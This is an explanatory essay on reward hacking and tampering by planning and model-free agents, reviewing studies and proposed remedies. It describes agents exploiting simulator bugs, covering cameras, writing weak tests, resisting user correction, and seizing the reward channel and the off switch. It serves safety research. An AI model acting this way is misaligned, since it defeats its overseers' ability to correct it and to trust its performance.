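A planner loses its advantage when the loophole depends on something its model has not learned. Suppose a physics simulator has a bug that throws a robot forward whenever its legs cross at a certain angle. A model trained on ordinary walking would probably predict a stumble, so the planner would have no reason to choose that movement. A model-free agent practising in the simulator would be thrown forward whenever its legs happened to cross at that angle, so it might find the bug first.

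The planner can also find the bug by accident while collecting data, rather than by planning. Its model may then learn the effect quickly, and the planner can exploit the bug by repeating it or combining it with other movements.

Many known simulator bugs came to light through trial and error. A copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* from April 2024 contains 62 entries, including these:

- An evolutionary algorithm playing the video game Q*bert triggered a bug that made the platforms blink and gave it close to a million points. The researchers did not know why.
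- PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, found that it could slip through walls in the game Sonic and score higher.
- An evolved program for landing aircraft created forces so large that they overflowed the simulator, which estimated them as zero and gave the landing a perfect score.

Pan and colleagues report another case from Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river. They rewarded their agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high reward by using a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running.

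Only three entries on the list clearly involve a learned world model. Two of them, the Doom agent and the planners that seek out poorly modelled parts of an environment, are cases of model exploitation. The third is the spinning Half-cheetah. The proportions are weak evidence of which kind of agent is more prone to gaming, because people submit striking examples and most of the agents in the collection had no world model.

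The Half-cheetah case comes closest to the foresight argument. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Rajan and colleagues produced the simulator's overflow error by automatically tuning the settings of PETS. PETS is a planner that uses the cross-entropy method with an ensemble of learned models.

In a later paper, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, some of the team (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explain that the agent could learn from experience to turn a stumble into a cartwheel. It then chained cartwheels together to go faster than it could by running. The planner combined familiar movements into something new, which fits the argument. But the agent learned those movements over up to 300 rounds of practice, with the model retrained between rounds. Neither account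 suggests that the model predicted the overflow, which looks like a side effect of going faster.

Foresight is much better at finding loopholes when the world model already contains the environment's bugs. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presents PlayFun, a program that plays old Nintendo games. PlayFun infers what counts as progress from a short recording of a person playing, then searches over possible inputs using an emulator, software that reproduces the console. The emulator is a perfect world model because PlayFun also plays the actual game in it.

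PlayFun has three entries on the list. It paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing, and in Bubble Bobble it deliberately died to reach the place where the character reappears. When it was about to lose a hockey game, it used a bug to make an opposing player disappear and forced a draw. A planner with a learned model could not have foreseen the disappearance unless its training had taught it that players can vanish.

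### Whether the planner expects a reward

Even if a planner predicts every step correctly, it will use a loophole only if it expects a reward at the end. Talvitie notes that research on learned models often assumes the planner already has the reward function. If so, the planner needs to predict only what the wall camera will record, and can then calculate the reward for a covered lens exactly as the real system would.

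A cleaning robot that plans with a reward predictor learned from experience may never have seen an image from a covered camera lens. The predictor might give a dark image a high score because it shows no mess, or a low one because it looks nothing like a clean room. If the score were low, the planner would miss the loophole. A model-free robot that covered its lens by accident would receive the real reward and could learn to do it again.

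The risk is greater when the agent's only reward is learned from human ratings. Further ratings can correct exploits that develop gradually, but a planner could go straight to an outcome that nobody has rated and that the reward predictor badly overrates.

Suppose people have rated thousands of pictures of tidy rooms, and a reward predictor trained on their ratings gives high scores to empty surfaces. A robot that plans with a world model might predict that throwing the owner's papers down a rubbish chute would score well, and do it without having tried it before. The owner's complaint would correct the predictor only after the papers were gone. A model-free robot could do the same, but it would first have to do it by accident or learn it through smaller mistakes that the owner might notice.

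A penalty for unfamiliar outcomes would make this less likely, if the system can detect them. But if the robot had often put packaging down the chute, the plan might look familiar.

### Limiting how far ahead the agent optimises

One way to prevent multi-step hacks is to stop later rewards from influencing earlier actions. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Camera Dropbox, a small grid where an agent is meant to push only one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent earns 1 for each block and loses 0.01 for each step, so it earns more by first obstructing the camera with a block and then pushing both blocks into the hole.

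If the intended solution took 10 steps, it would earn a reward of 0.90. If obstructing the camera and pushing in both blocks took 30 steps, it would earn 1.70. An agent has to look far enough ahead to connect obstructing the camera with the reward for the second block.

Farquhar and colleagues computed the agents' policies with *value iteration*, which calculates the value of each state by working backwards from later rewards. It uses the exact rules of the environment, so it is a form of planning with a perfect model. Only the agents with a long horizon obstructed the camera.

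An agent with a very short horizon might also fail to complete the task. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), adds an overseer's judgement to the immediate reward:

r_MONA = r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The agent maximises this sum for the current step only. It can still follow a long plan, but only if the overseer approves of each step. When approval was accurate, a one-step horizon was enough to produce the intended behaviour. When approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon, but some horizons still gave good results without the hack.

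MONA also worked for language models that Farquhar and colleagues trained without a world model. In one coding task, the model wrote its own tests and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but overly simple tests, so it earned a high reward even though its programs did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

Approval has to depend on whether an action looks sensible, not on the outcome it produces. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring loan summaries by having a frozen model make the loan decision and rewarding the result. The hack returned because a summary's tone could influence the frozen model too. An engineer who calculated approval by running a world model forward and adding up its predicted rewards would probably recreate the problem.

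Shortening a planner's search does not remove all its foresight if the planner also uses a value function, which estimates rewards beyond the end of the search. If TD-MPC2's search were cut from three steps to one, the agent could still prefer an action that prepares a hack.

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the coding task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. MONA also would not stop a robot from dropping a cloth over its own lens if that took a single action and the overseer did not object.

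A short horizon also rules out good strategies that the overseer would not recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Krakovna and colleagues (DeepMind, 2020) place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum of unexpected solutions. The two solutions differ in whether the specified goal was right, and Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart.

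### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained a planner with a learned world model and a model-free agent on the same flawed reward and compared how often they gamed it. Farquhar and colleagues used both value iteration and PPO in Camera Dropbox, but they were testing MONA, and value iteration used the environment's exact rules rather than a learned model.

Jueng's teaching tool provides another partial comparison. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and should reach the opposite corner, for a reward of 10, while avoiding two pits. Each ordinary step has a reward of −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to a positive number, then compared Q-learning with value iteration.

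| Reward for a pit | Best policy, from value iteration | Q-learning, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | Goes to the goal | Goes to a pit in all 10 |
| +20 | Goes to a pit | Goes to a pit in all 10 |

A pit is four steps from the start and the goal is eight. If the pit's reward is 5, it is worth 4.0 after discounting and penalties, while the goal is worth 6.4. The Q-learning agent still chose the pit because it kept falling in, which ended the episode before it found the goal. The pit becomes the better choice only when its reward exceeds about 7.8.

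At +5, the model-free agent's falls were not specification gaming, because it was doing badly even by the flawed reward, and *Specification gaming examples in AI* reserves the term for clear hacks, not merely suboptimal solutions. Counting falls alone would therefore wrongly suggest that this agent was more prone to gaming. At +20, both agents gamed the reward. The task cannot test foresight, since the pit is easy to find by accident, and value iteration did not have to learn how the grid works.

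A better experiment would put two loopholes with equal rewards in the same simulator. One would require eight familiar actions in an order that ordinary behaviour almost never produces. The other would depend on a bug missing from the planner's initial training data, such as a block that passes through one wall. The planner and the trial-and-error agent would receive the same observations and reward. The experimenter would compare them once when they have had equal amounts of real data, and again when they perform equally well on a version with no loopholes.

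The experimenter would record how many real steps each agent took before it first used each loophole, and what reward the planner predicted just beforehand. Correctly predicting a high reward would be evidence of foresight, while predicting a low reward would suggest that the planner found the loophole by accident. Testing a second planner that has the simulator's exact rules would show whether failures came from the learned model or from the search. Testing a Q-learning agent that replays stored experience would show how much a model-free method can achieve by combining steps from separate attempts.

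If the foresight argument is right, the planner should find the eight-action loophole with far less real experience than the Q-learning agent, and often carry it out correctly on the first try. It should have no such advantage in finding the bug. If the planner needed about as much real experience as the Q-learning agent to find both, foresight would be a poor reason to expect more gaming from agents with world models.

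## Whether a planner pursues the reward itself

The foresight argument assumes that an agent chooses actions because it predicts they will earn reward. Many trained agents may not work that way. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward usually shapes an agent's behaviour without becoming its goal.

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. An agent can score high without meeting this definition. The CoastRunners boat, for instance, may have learned to hit targets without any tendency to seek points in other ways.

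His argument concerns model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which make well-rewarded actions more likely. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters θ after an action by

Δθ = αR∇log π(a|s)

π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the change in the parameters that makes the action more likely. R is the reward that followed, and α sets the step size. The reward only scales the change, so the policy doesn't have to receive R as an input or predict it.

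Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a cleaning robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to put the rubbish there, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards the bin. If the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to press the button itself, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. But if the robot had hit the button by accident during training, the reward would have reinforced pressing it.

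Turner disputes the reply that selecting for high reward should produce agents that seek reward, arguing that training selects just as strongly for agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward.

Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training. In 2025 he conceded that language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen existing reward-seeking thoughts.

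### Searching on reward or on value

The most important exchange for world models is between Turner and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. The forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes Gwern's view that a broad range of algorithms do optimise reward. He objects to treating planners as a minor exception because he expects capable agents to plan.

They agree that AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, would pursue reward. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across these programs. No real computer could run AIXI, and Turner doubts that real training produces anything like it.

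AlphaZero is the disputed case. It searches ahead using the rules of the game, and a network estimates the chance of winning from the positions where the search stops. Gwern regards the network as a way to save computation. A deep enough search would reach finished games and score them by their actual results, so errors in the network's estimates would no longer matter. He also points out that when such programs are ahead, they give up pieces or territory if this makes victory safer, because they are rewarded for winning, whatever the margin.

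Turner replied that an agent does optimise reward if most of its optimisation comes from explicit search on reward. He argued that AlphaZero's search mostly uses a learned evaluator, which may track something that correlated with reward in the past.

TD-MPC2's scoring rule gives a rough idea of how much the balance between predicted rewards and the value function can vary. If every step earns a reward of 1, the three predicted rewards make up 1 − γ³ of a plan's score, and the value function supplies the rest. The predicted rewards' share is 27 percent at γ = 0.9 and 3 percent at γ = 0.99, where searching 100 steps ahead would raise it to 63 percent. Even a small share can decide between two plans that lead to equally valued states.

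Gwern expects experience to correct a value function until it matches the reward. That is plausible in Go, where an agent can play millions of games under fixed rules. It is less likely where conditions change, actions are irreversible, or there are too many options to try. A cleaning robot whose value function assigns too low a value to covering its camera may never try it, and would then be maximising a mistaken value function instead of its reward.

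Gwern also argues that model-free training can produce an agent that pursues reward. For example, a network might choose between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. A simple network without memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps doing so after someone moves the reward to the right one. A network that sees its past rewards, and has trained through many such switches, can learn to change levers after a few failures, even when its parameters no longer change. Conversely, engineers can train a habitual policy, which needs less compute, to copy a planner's choices.

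The lever example shows that a model-free method can produce an agent that responds to reward as it arrives. It doesn't show that the agent would be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because pulling the rewarded lever is both the task and the only way to get reward.

AlphaZero has a similar limitation. Even if Gwern is right that it optimises reward, it cannot plan to tamper with that reward, because its model contains only legal moves and it calculates the result of each imagined game from the rules. AIXI, by contrast, receives reward as part of its observations and predicts those observations, so if rewiring a sensor would produce high rewards, it can predict that.

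### Why a planner might change its own reward signal

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this difference formally. They write the reward at time t as

R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t represents the reward function in use at that time, which might be a file on a nearby computer. An agent can raise its predicted reward by improving S_t or by changing Θ_t. A standard agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, so it treats the two routes alike.

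They call editing the file *reward function tampering*, and feeding the function false information, as with a cloth over the lens, *input tampering*.

In an earlier paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them, and asked which of four AIXI-like agents would use it. They argued that a reward-seeking agent would use the box to set its reward to the maximum. An agent seeking to reach a goal would also use it, because it judges success from its observations. So would an agent seeking to predict its observations correctly. Only an agent seeking knowledge would avoid constant use, since the box would hide the world it was trying to learn about.

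A robot whose goal is to make its camera image match a photograph could succeed by holding the photograph in front of the camera. A goal-seeking agent could similarly meet its goal by manipulating its own observations, so the danger does not depend on having a numerical reward.

Ring and Orseau also calculated how confident the reward-seeking agent must be that the box exists. Let P be that probability and r̄ the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects without using the box. Trying the box is worth at least P, and ignoring it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box by the time

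P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.8 per step, the threshold is 83 percent. This is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes the agent earns nothing from trying a box that isn't there.

Tampering can be worthwhile at much lower odds if the agent can test it first and loses little reward when the test fails. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 0.8 per step, has a discount factor of 0.99, and is uncertain whether covering a wall camera would raise its reward to 1. Cleaning as intended is worth 80. If covering the camera works, the robot can leave it covered and collect 100. If it fails, the robot loses one step's reward and goes back to cleaning, for a total of 79.2. The test is worth trying if the chance of success is above about 4 percent. If a failed test would lead the owner to switch the robot off for good, the chance would have to exceed 80 percent.

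Ring and Orseau make generous assumptions about their agents, which are uncomputable, have explored enough to suspect that the box exists, and at first cannot die. When the researchers let the environment change the agent's code, a special case of the reward-seeking agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only aim was to keep its code intact, because the reward-seeking agent could get maximum reward from the box as long as it survived. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) accepts that AIXI would end up hijacking its reward, and concludes that nobody could make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks.

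*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for an agent that must learn its goal from observations. People might send a large reward to show that they like the state of the world. The agent could conclude instead that they like the reward being sent, and no observation can refute this.

Suppose a cleaning robot's reward appears as a number on a screen. The number has always been high when the room was clean, so the robot's goal could be a clean room or a high number. If the robot covers the camera and the owner types in a zero, the robot learns that the owner can also affect the number, but a high number could still be the goal. If the robot gives this possibility enough weight, it has a reason to take control of the screen, and perhaps to stop the owner from using the keyboard.

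For the conclusion to hold, the signal must be ambiguous, and the agent must plan, take the high-number hypothesis seriously, and find that it would lose little by testing it. The agent also needs a way to interfere that people cannot block. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* lists the assumption that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any winnable game. It notes that another assumption fails if an AI can take only a restricted set of actions, so the conclusion would not apply to a program that can only place stones on a board.

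Turner's essay disputes an earlier step in the argument, on the grounds that a policy shaped by past reward may never consider what its reward signal means. This is a good objection in the case of the robot trained with a bin and a button, but it doesn't apply to a planner built to predict its reward signal and choose the plan with the highest total. Even that planner must learn that tampering increases its reward before it will choose to tamper.

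Cohen and colleagues discuss their concerns about several possible remedies, including shortening planning horizons, imitating people, and inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Another approach keeps the planner but changes how it evaluates possible futures.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

A world model lets an agent ask what its present reward function would make of a future in which someone has changed that function. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation* and trace it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber on programs that can rewrite their own code. At time k, the agent replaces the usual sum of future rewards with

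R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …

Every predicted state now gets its score from Θ_k, the function in use when the agent makes the plan.

Suppose a cleaning robot's reward file gives a reward of 1 for each step in which the room is clean. Editing the file takes one step, and the edited version gives 10 per step whatever happens. Over ten steps, a robot that adds up the rewards it will receive can get 90 by editing the file and at most 10 by keeping the room clean. A robot that scores futures using the original file has no reason to edit it, because a future with an edited file and a dirty room scores 0.

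*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls this an elegant solution for model-based agents, which can simulate states and score them separately. The design is easiest to build when the agent knows its reward function.

The agent must still deal with its later choices, which will follow whatever reward function it has by then. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Stepping on one switch flips the reward for rocks, and stepping on another flips the reward for diamonds. Visiting the user corrects both rewards, and the direct route to the objects passes the user. The table shows what the best policy does in each design.

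| Agent | Effect on the reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the rewards it will receive | Sets both values to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses today's function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the switches | Rocks |
| Uses today's function and ignores later changes to it | Passes the user, who corrects it | Diamonds |

The agent that plans for later changes to its reward function resists the user's correction, because a corrected function would make it stop collecting rocks. The agent that ignores later changes plans as if it will always follow its current function, so it has no incentive to avoid the user. People can therefore fix mistakes in the function, but the agent also won't protect a good function from accidental damage.

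Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence its reward function under two conditions. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend on the state of the world, not on the function's own settings. The first condition fails if other people can read the function, since an agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

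An agent could also treat the user's feedback as evidence about a goal it cannot change. It would then welcome corrections it considered reliable. But it might go too far in seeking information, for instance by forcefully interrogating the user. It could also ignore a valid correction if its designers had given it a wrong model of how feedback relates to the user's wishes.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

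Evaluating future outcomes with the current reward function does not stop a cleaning robot from covering its camera. Covering the camera leaves that function unchanged, and the function gives the maximum reward to an image with no visible mess.

Everitt and colleagues' remedy for false inputs, first proposed by Bill Hibbard in 2012, also relies on a world model. The reward depends on the agent's belief about the world instead of its latest observation. A robot that remembers a sock on the floor should still believe the sock is there after covering its lens, so covering the lens does not increase its reward.

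In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own lens. A standard agent covers its whole view with them and walks to the goal area. The agent can also clear its lens and see the real diamonds again, so a model trained to predict future observations would predict better if it tracked where they are. A reward based on those tracked locations could favour moving real diamonds.

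This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs. MuZero's internal state need not represent the sock at all. Retraining the world model could also change how it encodes a belief. A pair of numbers such as (0.9, 0.1) might mean "probably clean" before an update and "probably dirty" afterwards, so an unchanged reward function would start to reward a dirty sock.

The beliefs also have to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges this but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than tampering. Its example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Still, model errors can also do harm when reward is based on beliefs, since the agent could earn reward for a room it wrongly believes is clean.

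Neither remedy helps if the reward function describes the wrong task. A robot whose reward function rewards hiding toys will push them under the sofa without changing that function or covering its camera. If it also protects its current reward function from changes, it will preserve the flaw. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify a good reward and how to turn their designs into practical algorithms.

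If the agent's current reward function is a learned predictor, it may score plans much as the original function would, provided it has trained only on untampered rewards. Once it trains on rewards received after tampering, it learns to predict those too, and starts to score plans that involve tampering more highly.

### Rejecting experiences that would teach a hack

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to keep such experiences out of training. Their method, MCVL, adds a check to an ordinary model-free learner. Whenever the agent receives a reward that differs noticeably from its prediction, the check works as follows:

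1. It makes two copies of the learner and gives them equal amounts of further training, one with the new experience and one without.
2. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states, using either the true environment or a learned model of it.
3. It scores both with the agent's current reward predictor and value function.
4. It keeps the new experience if the policy that learned from it scores at least as well. Otherwise it discards the experience and resets the environment.

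Looking far ahead matters because the check was unreliable when Opryshko and colleagues compared policies before and after a single update. The policy changed only once the value function had begun to assign the hack a higher value, and by then the agent also scored the hack higher.

One test of MCVL used Box Moving, a small game in which an agent steps on arrows to move a box up or down. The designers want the box to go up, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5, and the most profitable way to keep triggering it also moves the box down. The ordinary learner learned to do this. MCVL rejected the experiences that led to this strategy and performed as well as an agent trained on the true reward. In a variant where collecting the bonus did not interfere with moving the box up, MCVL accepted the bonus, so it was not refusing every surprising reward.

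The main experiments used the game's true rules for the second step. In another test, Opryshko and colleagues replaced those rules with a small network trained on 50 episodes of random play. The agent still avoided the hack and matched an agent trained on the true reward. The network only had to be accurate enough to rank two policies correctly. But Box Moving is a very simple environment, and they did not test a learned model on any other task.

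MCVL also worked in three other small grids and three simulated robot tasks, though in one of the grids, Tomato Watering, it needed a model supplied by the researchers. In that grid, stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. MCVL avoided the bucket only when the supplied model tracked the real tomatoes, because a model that predicted what the agent would see would have shown every tomato as watered.

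Whether the agent avoids hacks depends on its first idea of what is good, which it learns from initial data with few or no hacks. For the grid tasks, Opryshko and colleagues collected these data in safe versions with the loophole removed. For the robot tasks, they used random movement, which rarely triggered the hack. Without this early training, MCVL hacked as much as the ordinary learner in Box Moving. With 300 steps of it, every run avoided the hack.

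Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's scores are always within ε of the true return, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. Making ε small is hard because it requires a reward predictor that already agrees closely with what the designers intended. The researchers acknowledge that MCVL would not have stopped the CoastRunners boat if the agent had learned from the start that hitting targets is good.

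A simpler experiment by Opryshko and colleagues helps show how much of the benefit came from the check. They fixed the reward predictor after initial training and had a model-free learner use its predictions in place of the real rewards, without checking new experiences. This learner matched an agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, where the agent should avoid a forbidden shortcut even when nobody is watching, the learner failed badly while MCVL succeeded. In one run of a robot task, the policy exploited errors in the fixed predictor and its true performance collapsed.

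A model-free agent can therefore also judge its experience by an earlier reward function, so world models are not the only way to reduce the incentive to tamper. But a world model also allows an agent to reject tampering before trying it. MCVL does not use its model this way, because it checks an experience only after the agent has had it. A robot using MCVL might cover its camera once before learning not to do so again. That would be too late if the first attempt also disabled the owner's off switch.

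## Checking a plan by viewing its predicted outcome

If the robot plans with a world model that predicts images, its owner can watch a plan's predicted result as a video before the robot acts, and reject any plan that would cover the camera. A model-free agent produces no such preview, which is a reason to expect specification gaming to be easier to catch in agents with world models.

People can use previews to approve individual plans just before the agent acts, or to judge imagined behaviour during training so that the agent learns a better reward. Most of the experiments concern training.

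### ReQueST

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It works as follows:

1. A world model learns from recordings of earlier behaviour, which can be random.
2. A search generates imagined trajectories that a person's judgement would be most useful for.
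3. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of networks learns to predict these labels. Each label has a fixed reward.
4. The search and labelling repeat until the person is satisfied with the reward model. Only then does a planner use it in the real environment.

The search looks for a trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability the world model gives the trajectory, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. J measures how informative the trajectory is, and ReQueST uses four versions of it in turn. The first is the predicted reward, which leads the search to behaviour that the reward model may overrate. The second is the negative of the predicted reward, which leads the search to dangerous behaviour. The third favours trajectories that the networks disagree about, and the fourth favours trajectories unlike those already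 labelled.

A planner exploits a flawed reward because it searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. ReQueST runs the same search inside a learned world model, where a person can correct the reward before the agent acts on it.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a square map with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner and rarely came near the trap in the upper right. In the test, it started in the upper right. Two baselines asked for labels only on real trajectories from the training environment. One chose actions to maximise the current learned reward, and the other acted at random. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75 percent. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

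They also measured how often each reward model wrongly classified a neutral or unsafe state as good, since an agent could exploit such mistakes. The initial demonstrations moved up and to the right until they reached the goal, so the reward model at first predicted that going further in that direction would also be good. ReQueST's search went straight to the upper right corner, where the user labelled the states neutral. Later searches settled inside the goal, and the final reward model rarely made this mistake, while the baselines' reward models still did.

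This was an easy test of previews. The "user" was a program with access to the true reward. The researchers wrote the map's dynamics by hand, and each query was a single jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map, so there was no video from a learned model to misread. ReQueST's advantage also depended on starting the test in a different place from training. When the starting points matched, it did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse.

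### Real reviewers in a 3D game

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the experiment with real people and a world model that predicted images. The agent's task was to eat three apples in a 3D game. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the game to provide data for the world model. Contractors then spent 10 hours judging 700 short imagined clips by drawing a curve to show how well the agent was doing at each moment.

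In one version of the game, the distance between two red blocks signaled the reward, so agents could tamper with the reward and raise it by pushing the blocks apart. The model-free agent did this and barely performed the task. ReQueST's agent was the only one that could perform the task, because the contractors had given very low ratings whenever the imagined agent came close to a block.

The experiment is almost a direct comparison of planning and model-free learning, except that the agents had different rewards. The model-free agent received its reward through the blocks, while ReQueST's reward came from the contractors' curves, which the blocks could not change. The result is therefore good evidence for human feedback on imagined behaviour, but not for world models alone.

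In another version, the agent could fall off a cliff. The model-free agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to, while the only falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. After training, however, the model-free agent ate all three apples, and ReQueST's agent averaged two.

The agent still used one hack in the real game. The contractors' curves rewarded being close to an apple, so an agent could score well by standing next to one without eating it. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away to trigger the bonus, then turned back and did it again.

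Reviewing imagined clips was unlikely to prevent this, because the search that produced the clips maximised the learned reward without the bonus. The contractors were also told to draw a high value close to an apple and zero once the apple was out of view. If they had seen the trick and followed these instructions, they would have drawn the pattern that triggers the bonus. Reviewers need to see behaviour optimised for the score that the planner will use, and they need a way to reject a whole trajectory.

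### Preferences with safety reasons

ReQueST's search is slow. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues ran it with a real user on a car-racing game, and each clip took more than three minutes to generate. Reaching ReQueST's safest result would have taken the user 242 minutes of waiting and about 102 minutes of labelling.

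The paper's own method, DROPJ, replaces the search with a person who drives inside the world model for five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The person then watches 500 pairs of short clips from this driving, which takes about 66 minutes. For each pair, they judge whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one they prefer.

DROPJ gives safety more weight through the way it trains the reward model. If the model predicts total rewards of R_A and R_B for the two clips, it estimates the probability that the person prefers clip A as

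e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Training moves this probability towards 1 if only clip A is safe, and towards 0.75 if both are safe and the person prefers A. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards for safe and unsafe clips further apart.

A planner using this reward drove on the grass significantly less than planners trained on preferences without safety judgements. It also drove more cautiously and scored lower than the best of those planners. When a second person supplied the answers, the car never touched the grass in 10 trials and averaged 2,086 points. A model-free agent trained on the game's true reward averaged around 2,800 points, but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning.

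DROPJ beat ReQueST, but not simply because it used a person's imagined drives. With the same kind of labels as ReQueST, those drives led to a higher score, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), and there was no clear difference in time on the grass. Using DROPJ's preferences and safety judgements then improved both measures significantly.

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, so the researchers had to choose how to weight each danger. Giving grass slightly less weight than the other dangers made the car avoid all other cars and almost all potholes, but it drove on the grass more. Giving collisions slightly less weight also made the car hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them. These weights are part of the specification, and designers can get them wrong.

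DROPJ is less suited than ReQueST to finding reward hacks, because its clips show only what a person thought of trying. It includes no search for behaviour that the finished reward model scores too highly, and a planner might find such behaviour on the real track. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest following DROPJ with a few rounds of ReQueST's search to cover situations the person missed.

### Searching for a future that goes wrong

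A plan can have several possible outcomes, and a preview usually shows just one. If a plan has a 20 percent chance of spilling coffee, a single accurate preview will show no spill 80 percent of the time. Ten independent previews would all show no spill 11 percent of the time, or 90 percent of the time if the chance of a spill were 1 percent.

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for the bad outcome instead of waiting for it to appear. Their world models generate video by starting with random noise and refining it. For a fixed set of actions, the starting noise determines which future the video shows. StressDream adjusts this noise to increase

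log p(yes) − log p(no)

These are the probabilities that a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, answers yes or no when asked whether the video shows a particular failure. A second term keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. Without this term, the method often produced failures that could not really happen in tests on a simulated car with unreliable steering.

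The world model's ordinary previews were often too optimistic, and predicted 54 of 100 recorded failures by a robot arm. StressDream increased that to 94. It showed coffee beans spilling from an open bag but not from a closed one, so it did not simply produce whatever failure the researchers described.

Seo and colleagues then used StressDream to improve π0.5, a vision-language-action policy. They took 40 successful demonstrations of each task and gave a tenth of the usual weight to any that failed in the StressDream video, since these had probably succeeded by luck. This raised the policy's success rate from 39 to 71 percent, and it did better on every task than a policy trained with equal weights.

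π0.5 chooses its actions without a world model. Developers can therefore preview the behaviour of a model-free agent by training a world model separately, which removes much of the advantage that planners seemed to have. The model-free agent's preview may even be more reliable, because the agent did not choose its actions for how well they turn out in that model.

### When a preview exposes a hack

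Suppose a cleaning robot with an accurate world model plans to earn reward by dropping a cloth over its camera lens. The preview shows the cloth coming down and then darkness. Even an owner who knows nothing about the reward function can see that this is not cleaning and reject the plan.

Now suppose the reward is right, but the model wrongly predicts that a fast sweep will clear the table without knocking over a glass. The preview shows a clean table and an intact glass, so the owner approves the plan and the glass breaks. The planner chose this sweep because of the mistaken prediction, so the preview is wrong about what the owner needed to check. Tian and colleagues' warning scores were close to chance on such plans because they relied on the same predictions. Nothing in the video suggests a problem, though an owner who has seen glasses fall might still be suspicious.

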